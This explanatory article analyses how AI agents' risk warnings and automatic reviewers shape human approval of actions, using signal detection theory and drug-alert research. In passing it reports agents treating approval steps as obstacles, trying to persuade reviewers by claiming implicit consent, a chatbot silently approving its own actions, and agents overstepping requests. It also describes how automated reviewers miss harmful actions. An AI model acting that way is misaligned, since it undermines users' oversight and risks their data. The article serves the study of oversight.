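# How the wording of an AI agent's risk warnings affects whether people approve the right actions

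## What an approval prompt asks of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many agents ask a person to allow or deny some of these actions before taking them. An approval prompt is the screen or message where the person answers. It may include a risk warning, usually a sentence or two on what harm the action could do and how likely that harm is.

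Suppose a developer has asked an agent to tidy up the order system of an online shop. The agent proposes to run a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding or removing a column. The approval prompt might carry any one of these texts:

- "This migration will delete the delivery notes."
- "This migration may delete the delivery notes."
- "Run this migration on the orders database?"

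The text with "will" is a categorical warning because it states the consequence as certain, while the text with "may" is a hedged warning because it states the same consequence as uncertain. The bare question contains no risk warning, so the developer has to work out the danger from the script. Any of the three could appear above the same command, and only the command determines what happens to the delivery notes.

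### Two kinds of error

Whether the developer should allow the migration depends on which database it would change. The deletion is harmless on a test copy, but on the live database it could destroy the only record of where customers want their parcels left. Drawing on their work on the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak likewise write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another.

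People also judge a request by whether it fits the job they gave the agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 67% said they were less likely to grant an agent's request if it did not match the task, nearly as many as the 69% who were wary of deleting files. A harmful action is therefore one the person would deny if they knew exactly what it would do and whether the task called for it.

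| | The action is harmful | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The person allows it** | Unsafe approval | Correct approval |
| **The person denies it** | Correct denial | Needless denial |

Answering approval prompts correctly means approving safe actions and denying unsafe ones. Someone who denies everything never makes an unsafe approval but gets no work out of the agent, while approving everything avoids needless denials but gives no protection. A frightening warning can make people deny more safe actions as well as more unsafe ones, so a fall in unsafe approvals is not enough to show that a warning is good.

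An unsafe approval can lose data for good, while a needless denial often causes only a detour. But detours add up, and people respond by removing the prompts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe this among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some frustrated users switch to a mode with no approval step. Others write standing rules that approve every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do.

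### How an agent's warning differs from an alarm

Most research on warnings is about devices and software with fixed messages. A smoke alarm makes the same sound every time, and a laboratory can measure how often it goes off without a fire. A browser shows millions of people the same few sentences about an unsafe site, so its engineers can compare versions and keep the one that works best.

An agent can write a new warning for every action, in wording that has never been tested on anyone. The action may also be new. A phone app asks for access to a known resource, such as the camera or the contacts list, but a coding agent, as Salerno and colleagues point out, chooses its commands as it works, and the developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether the job needs it.

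An AI agent's warning is about an action the agent itself proposed, whereas a browser's warning is about a site the user chose to visit. Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, and that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. They therefore give the decision to a separate agent with the narrower job of judging the proposed action.

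Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineers wanted to stop the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved the action. When the reviewer could also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools, it did worse on a test set of actions that overstepped what users had asked for. Because the comparison added both at once, it doesn't show how much harm the agent's messages did on their own. A person at an approval prompt does see the agent's explanation, which may be the only one available.

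Even an agent with no bias towards approval can misjudge the danger. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as when an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test resource, or another person's code branch for its own. The company's internal incident log includes attempted migrations against a production database, the live system that customers depend on. An agent that mistook the shop's live database for a test copy might write a mild warning or none, and confident wording would make the mistake harder to notice.

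Many products avoid these difficulties by giving no risk warning. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen paused to ask for approval while the agent was working, usually by showing the raw command on a single line. A few added an explanation of why the action was risky, as Google's Gemini CLI did when it asked for wider permissions.

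An approval prompt that shows only a raw command cannot exaggerate the risk, but it can hide much of what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. One prompt showed only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

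### What people approve in practice

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which are written descriptions of the changes the agent proposes, shown before it edits anything.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The higher rejection rate for plans only partly supports that reading. According to Anthropic's documentation, users reject a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so some of the 39% must be requests for a better plan from people who saw no danger in the old one. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Still,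 the 39% shows that users of this product are willing to reject what the agent proposes.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most actions are harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts concern harmful actions. A careful developer who denies exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who denies 30 harmless actions that look odd and approves all the harmful ones.

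The available evidence suggests that the real share of harmful actions is small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the sample included tool calls of every kind, and those that trigger an approval prompt may well be riskier than average.

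Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical batch of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720. If its verdicts were right, a perfectly attentive person would have approved 99% of those prompts, compared with 100% for someone who approved them all without reading.

A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents gives better evidence of inattention (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). The developers reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools.

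Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than those who knew of none, with 70% often approving actions without close review, compared with 43%. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

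Respondents surveyed by Salerno and colleagues described themselves as somewhat more careful. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate their diligence.

An approval rate also excludes every action that ran without a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of these people supervise the agent by interrupting it instead. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, twice the share among newcomers, but they also interrupted it mid-task more often, in about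 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

Testing whether people catch harmful actions requires knowing which actions are harmful. Anthropic met this requirement in 2026 by planting dangerous commands among ordinary prompts.

### The move to automatic review

During 2026 the makers of several coding agents handed most approvals to a second model. OpenAI released its version for Codex in April. Cursor made a similar reviewer the default for new users. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October it said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor, with exceptions such as organisations that have a special configuration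 for health data.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written about what to allow, deny or ask about. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, which checks for actions that are destructive, reach outside the user's systems or go beyond the request. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent tries another approach.

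People get far fewer questions this way. In OpenAI's batch of 10,000 actions, interruptions fell from 720 to 3. The reviewer denied 7 actions, and in 4 of those cases the agent found a safer alternative by itself. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once.

Anthropic's documentation sets out what still produces a prompt in Claude Code's auto mode. The main cases are these:

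- The user or their organisation has asked for a prompt before that kind of action.
- The agent tries for the first time to read a file outside the project folder.
- A command would delete something critical, such as the user's home directory. In the terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command.
- The reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in the session.

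The remaining prompts are a different sample from the old ones. Under manual approval, roughly one in a hundred of OpenAI's prompts concerned an action that the reviewer would have stopped. After the change, the reviewer had already objected to each of the three actions that led to an interruption. Some of those objections will be mistaken, but a person who still allows almost everything is now doing so with a much riskier set of actions.

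The reviewer also lets some harmful actions through, and no person is asked to approve them. In Anthropic's tests, an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

Users may not always know who approved an action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June, including chatbots and a browser agent. Some asked for permission constantly, but the Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user.

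The developer would probably still be asked about the shop's migration, because Claude Code's reviewer blocks migrations of production databases by default. The developer can clear such a block by giving permission in the conversation, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the message must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" does not clear a block on overwriting a shared code history, because it doesn't name the branch. The developer therefore needs to know what the danger is. In most sessions the agent receives only the name of the rule it broke, so it often has to explain the danger itself, and that explanation is a risk warning. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

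## Measuring whether approvals separate harmful from harmless actions

A good warning leads people to deny more of the harmful actions without denying more of the harmless ones. Testing a warning therefore requires measuring both H, the share of harmful actions that people deny, and F, the share of harmless actions that they needlessly deny. The rate of unsafe approvals is 1 − H, the share of harmful actions that people approve.

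Researchers often report only one of the two. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to every one. The score is perfect, but someone with no memory who says "yes" to everything would get it too. The test can distinguish these two people only if it also includes new faces. An approval study likewise needs harmless actions as well as harmful ones, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on harmful actions alone.

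Some recent studies of AI agents measure both how many harmful actions people block and how many harmless ones they allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan recorded how much of this overreach people blocked and how many of the required actions still went through. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did the same in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which compared four approval interfaces. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the most demanding form of human oversight as intervening when an AI system is wrong and trusting it when it works well.

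### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory turns H and F into two more informative numbers. Psychologists and statisticians developed its modern form in the early 1950s to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that every action looks more or less dangerous to the person judging it. Each impression is a position on a line from "looks fine" to "looks disastrous". Harmful actions are further along the line on average, but they overlap with harmless ones. For example, a command that empties a temporary folder can look alarming, and a script that wipes a customer table can look safe because it has a dull name. The person chooses a cut-off on the line and denies every action beyond it.

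Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average harmful action and the average harmless one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the person's cut-off, in the same unit. A positive c means that the person wants strong evidence of harm before denying, and a negative c means that they deny readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

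d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a normal, bell-shaped curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A developer who denies 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Anyone who denies both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0, whatever the rate, because their decisions are unrelated to whether an action is harmful.

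The d′ measured at an approval prompt depends on both the reader and the warning. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) assigns one sensitivity to a person and another to the automatic classifier that advises them. An agent that writes risk warnings is also a kind of classifier. Its warnings can raise the reader's d′ if they match the real danger or help the reader understand the command.

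Radiology and jury instructions both illustrate the difference between d′ and c. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this went unexplained until researchers found that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to report a problem. Jury instructions are a closer parallel to warnings because they also use words to guide a decision. Changing the definition of reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

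### How a frightening warning can look like a success

Suppose the online shop's agent writes mild warnings, and the developer denies 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones. When the agent switches to alarming language, the developer denies 98% of harmful actions and 50% of harmless ones. Unsafe approvals fall from 16% to 2%, but d′ is about 2 in both cases, so the developer is no better at telling the live database from the test copy. Only c has changed, from 0 to about −1, because the developer now denies more actions of both kinds.

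If ten in every 1,000 prompts concern harmful actions, the alarming wording prevents 1.4 unsafe approvals per 1,000 prompts and adds 337 needless denials, or about 240 for each unsafe approval prevented. The wording might be worth using if every harmful action destroyed the company, but readers of a study that reported only unsafe approvals would not see the added denials.

Advice from a machine can leave people's sensitivity mostly unchanged. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with different prior information about identity in each of three conditions. The confidence intervals for d′, a measure of sensitivity, overlapped across all three, so the experiment did not clearly show that the information changed how well people could tell faces apart.

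Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared language models on a test of when to use a tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when averaged over cases where they should have used the tool and cases where they shouldn't have. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

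Dong and colleagues also retrained four models to act more readily, which did not significantly change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too eager. A warning that changes only c should have similarly mixed effects on people, making readers who approve too freely more accurate and cautious readers less accurate.

### How strict a reader should be

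The best criterion depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, set out the standard formula. For approvals it becomes:

β = (share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (cost of a needless denial ÷ cost of an unsafe approval)

best c = ln β ÷ d′

Each cost is how much worse the wrong answer is than the right one for that kind of action, and ln is the natural logarithm. The reader should deny an action when its appearance is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. β is higher when harmful actions are rarer, which makes approval more sensible, and lower when their harm is more severe.

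Suppose 1% of the shop's prompts concern harmful actions, a needless denial wastes 15 minutes, and an unsafe approval takes five hours to repair. Harmless prompts then outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, and an unsafe approval takes up 20 times as much time as a needless denial, so β is 99 ÷ 20, or 4.95. The table shows the best results readers of different sensitivity can achieve.

| Reader | Best c | Harmful actions denied | Harmless actions denied | Hours lost per 1,000 prompts |
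|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | – | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| d′ = 1 | 1.60 | 14% | 2% | 48 |
| d′ = 2 | 0.80 | 58% | 4% | 30 |
| d′ = 3 | 0.53 | 83% | 2% | 14 |

For a reader with a d′ of 1, the best policy still approves 86% of the harmful actions. It saves about 2.4 hours per 1,000 prompts compared with approving everything, but reading those prompts at ten seconds each takes 2.8 hours, so approving without reading is a reasonable choice. A warning that frightened this reader into a stricter criterion would increase the losses. Raising d′ from 1 to 2 would save about 18 hours.

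The best criterion depends on how much harm an unsafe approval would do. If it wasted 50 hours, the best criterion for a reader with a d′ of 2 would be −0.35. They would deny 91% of harmful actions and 26% of harmless ones, and the harm prevented would outweigh the needless denials. Strong wording can therefore be appropriate when the possible loss is large. If it appears mainly on harmful actions, it will also raise d′, because it will help the reader tell them from harmless ones.

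People tend to adjust their criterion less than the optimal amount given by the formula. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which participants told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. The best criterion was −0.4, but participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, and those with symptoms averaged 0.05. If approvals follow the same pattern, people will be too strict about harms that are rare and easy to repair, and too lenient about the most damaging ones.

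### Anthropic's planted commands

The largest test of approvals so far comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

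The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it allowed.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. By the formula above, a person with little to lose should approve freely. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts, but weaker evidence about how many they miss when their own data is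 at risk.

Anthropic published no figure for how often the testers denied harmless prompts, so their d′ is unknown. A rough estimate can borrow the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject in production. If the testers denied 3% of harmless prompts, then:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −½(−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

On this assumption, the testers were poor at telling the two kinds of command apart and very reluctant to deny either. A c of 1.49 would be the best choice for someone with their d′ if 1% of actions were harmful and an unsafe approval did about 31 times as much harm as a needless denial. On a real project, many clearly dangerous commands do far more harm than that.

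But the estimate depends heavily on the borrowed figure. If the testers had denied 7% of harmless prompts, as Anthropic's earlier approval figure implies, d′ would be 0.38. If they had denied 0.5%, it would be about 1.5.

The fall from 17% to 5% is just as hard to interpret. The table shows two explanations, both starting from a harmless-denial rate of 3%.

| | Harmful denied | Harmless denied | d′ | c |
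|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if harmless denials stay at 3% | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if harmless denials fall to 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

If the testers still denied 3% of harmless prompts, they had lost most of their ability to recognise danger, but if that rate fell to 0.5%, they recognised danger as well as before and had become more reluctant to deny prompts. The criterion, c, rises even if the rate stays at 3%, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, which shifts as the averages get closer. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, who may have differed in other ways.

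The two explanations call for different remedies. Clearer warnings might restore lost sensitivity, while a reminder of the stakes might correct a raised criterion. Factory quality inspectors also often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion, and that the remedies for it would fail if the cause were lost sensitivity. A change of criterion is therefore a reasonable guess for Anthropic's testers too, but the comparison is imperfect because inspectors don't have an agent telling them that the next item is probably fine.

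The early version of Anthropic's automatic reviewer shows how misleading one error rate can be. Its fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic then added a slower second stage to reconsider whatever the first had flagged, which raised misses to 17% but cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. The two stages together separated harmful from ordinary actions better than the first alone, with d′ rising from about 2.9 to 3.6. They were also less inclined to block, with c moving from about −0.1 to 0.8. These values are approximate because the test included so few harmful actions.

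### Why confidence and effort are poor substitutes

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful, so a company may instead ask people how sure they are or log how much checking they do. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared both measures with the harmful actions people caught.

In the study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

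Participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. Their confidence was still a poor indicator of whether they had fixed a defect, averaging 4.22 after a fix and 3.94 after a miss.

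In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but in 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

In one task, the agent's code for a billing program ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but could not reveal the fault. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, the shop's developer could spend several minutes reading the migration script without checking which database it would run on.

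The time participants spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had recognised the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they recognised it, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairing the defect, so long reviews may partly be a result of catching a problem. Ratings of thoroughness helped to distinguish catches from misses only when compared with the same person's usual rating, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish them.

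These were short exercises with defects planted by the researchers, and participants judged finished code rather than a command about to run. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to other work. The weak link between confidence and success is more relevant to approvals, since a developer answering an approval prompt has even less time to discover a mistake.

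### What the formulas assume

The formulas for d′ and c assume that people's impressions of harmful and harmless actions follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, a change in criterion alone can make d′ appear to change. The assumption is doubtful for agents' actions, because harmful ones range from a blatant deletion to a subtle leak and may vary much more than harmless ones in how dangerous they look. Researchers can't test it with allow-or-deny answers. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend asking people to rate each case on a scale, for example from "certainly harmless" to "certainly harmful". Researchers can then plot H against F at every cut-off, and the area under that curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal spread.

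The model also doesn't account for prompts that people approve without reading. Suppose a developer has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 but reads only one prompt in six and approves the rest unread. They would deny about 14% of harmful actions and 2.6% of harmless ones, which gives an apparent d′ of about 0.9. That is close to the estimate for Anthropic's testers, so they may have judged well on the few prompts they read and approved the rest unread, in which case better wording would not have changed those approvals.

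Pooling data from different people also distorts d′. If two readers both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of 0 and the other a c of 2, averaging their rates gives 50% of harmful actions denied and 8% of harmless ones, for a d′ of only 1.4. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise combining data only from people with similar sensitivity and criterion. Anthropic's experiment had to pool its testers because each saw only one dangerous command, so each tester's H could only be 0% or 100%.

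Rates of 0% and 100% are a problem even in longer tests, because z is infinite at both. A common correction replaces a count of zero with half a case, so someone who denied none of 40 harmless actions gets an F of 0.5 ÷ 40, or 1.25%. Wixted recommends such corrections for occasional extreme scores, but regards many extreme scores as a sign that the test is too easy, too short or strongly biased towards one answer. With one planted command per person, the correction would set everyone's H to 50%, whether they denied the command or approved it. Comparing two wordings reliably takes far more than one planted test per person.

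A criterion measured in a study may not carry over to real work. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the actions were overreach, but in a real product the share may be nearer 1%. People who notice that many requests are suspicious have good reason to deny more readily, so the same person could deny less readily in real work and show a much higher c.

Finally, someone has to decide which actions count as harmful. Planted commands must be ones that almost anyone would deny, so they are easier to judge than a migration that suits one developer but disrupts another's work. Less obvious cases make the test more realistic, but people disagree more about the right answers. If a tenth of the actions labelled harmful were actually harmless, a reader with a true d′ of 2 would score about 1.7, and the test would count some of their correct approvals as unsafe.

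## Deciding how often to warn

An agent can attach a risk warning to every approval prompt, or only to prompts where it has some evidence of danger. This choice affects the positive predictive value of its warnings, which is the share that concern a real harm. An agent that warns about 5 harmful actions and 15 harmless ones has a positive predictive value of 25%.

This value limits what wording can achieve. Suppose the shop's developer can't read migration scripts and must rely only on the agent's warnings. Of twelve warnings in the same words, one is true. The developer can deny all twelve actions and be wrong about eleven, or approve all twelve and let the harmful one through. Stronger wording makes the developer more likely to deny an action, and milder wording less likely, but neither helps identify the true warning.

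### Predictive value and the base rate

The positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the detector, meaning whatever process decides when to warn. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

positive predictive value = (h × b) ÷ [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate of harmful actions, h is the share of harmful actions that trigger a warning, and f is the share of harmless actions that trigger one. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 1% of actions are harmful, the share of warnings that are correct is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If 20% are harmful, it is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

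| Per 1,000 actions | 1% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions with a warning | 9 | 180 |
| Harmless actions with a warning | 99 | 80 |
| Harmful actions without a warning | 1 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 69% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Its warning always multiplies the odds of harm by nine, but if harm was very unlikely before the warning, it is still unlikely afterward. If an agent warned about every action, h and f would both be 100% and its positive predictive value would equal the base rate, so the reader would learn nothing about any particular action from its warnings.

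A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. In the earlier example, a needless denial wastes 15 minutes and an unsafe approval takes five hours to repair, so the developer should deny any action with more than about a 5% chance of harm. Denying twelve actions that each have an 8% chance of harm would waste about two and three-quarter hours on average, while approving them would lead to about five hours of repairs. If the damage took only an hour to repair, the threshold would rise to 20%, and it would be better to approve all twelve actions.

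The agent's maker can raise the positive predictive value by requiring more evidence before the agent warns. If the detector remains equally able to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones but wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones, it will catch about 59% of the harmful ones. At a base rate of 1%, warnings fall from 108 per 1,000 actions to about 16, and the positive predictive value rises from 8% to 37%. However, four of the ten harmful actions now carry no warning, instead of one. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the 108 warnings people would have heeded.

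Automatic review raises the base rate of harmful actions by removing most harmless ones before a person sees them. If a reviewing model is as good as the original detector and passes on only the actions it flags, 8% of the actions that reach a person will be harmful. A second warning of the same quality would then be right 45% of the time, if its errors were independent of the reviewing model's. They probably wouldn't be, because a script with a misleading name can fool both.

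When harm is rare, the predictive value of a warning depends more on a low rate of false alarms than on a high rate of catches. The early version of Claude Code's reviewer missed many harmful actions, but it wrongly blocked so few ordinary ones that about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct at a base rate of 1%, and 17% at a base rate of 0.1%. The actions such a reviewer misses also need attention. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

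### What doctors do with drug alerts

Medicine has the longest record of people overriding written warnings. Prescribing software interrupts a clinician when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. The clinician can change the order or override the alert, much as a developer can approve an action despite an AI agent's warning. A 2006 review found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of these alerts (cited in Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*).

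Many of those overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46% to 96%. In most of them, pharmacists, physicians or nurses later used patient records and clinical guidelines to judge whether the overrides were justified. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Common reasons for overriding were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had already tolerated the drug.

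The override rate is a poor guide to how many overrides are mistakes. In Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing, which Poly and colleagues included, clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often. The final column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate, which assumes that the rated overrides were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
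|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would put as much effort into allergy alerts, which clinicians were mostly right to override, as into kidney alerts, which they were mostly wrong to override. The allergy alerts needed to appear less often. The kidney alerts may have needed clearer text, but a clinician who has just dismissed several pointless allergy alerts may not read it. All five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

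These ratings are based on the reasons clinicians gave, and a clinician can pick a plausible reason from a list without reading the alert. The ratings also leave out the alerts that clinicians accepted, so they don't show how often an alert led a clinician to drop a good prescription.

### Too many alerts or too much repetition

"Alert fatigue", a common explanation for overrides, covers two different problems. Ancker and colleagues distinguished overload, in which a clinician gets too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, from desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect with repetition. The remedy for overload is fewer useless alerts, while changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitisation.

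They tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower, so someone who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit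 accepted more of the reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complicated conditions.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders before the new ones arrived. In an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, which the paper also discusses, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

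Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so the acceptance rate had little room to fall and the results could not support either explanation. The study was also observational, and nobody judged whether individual overrides were appropriate. It used repeated alerts as a proxy for useless ones because checking more than a million alerts by hand was impractical.

It still makes sense to cut repeated warnings. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, and for drug alerts they overrode 99.9%. If the shop's developer has approved a migration on the test copy, a second warning about running it there adds nothing. The agent should warn again when something relevant has changed, especially if the target is now the live database. However, cutting useless alerts may help only modestly. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction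 alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

### The cry-wolf effect

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms, which hospital records can't do because busy clinics differ from quiet ones in many ways. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four such experiments, with 256 students in all. Each student worked in a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to send containers for rework while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. A light showed red if an automatic check had found a fault and green if it had not.

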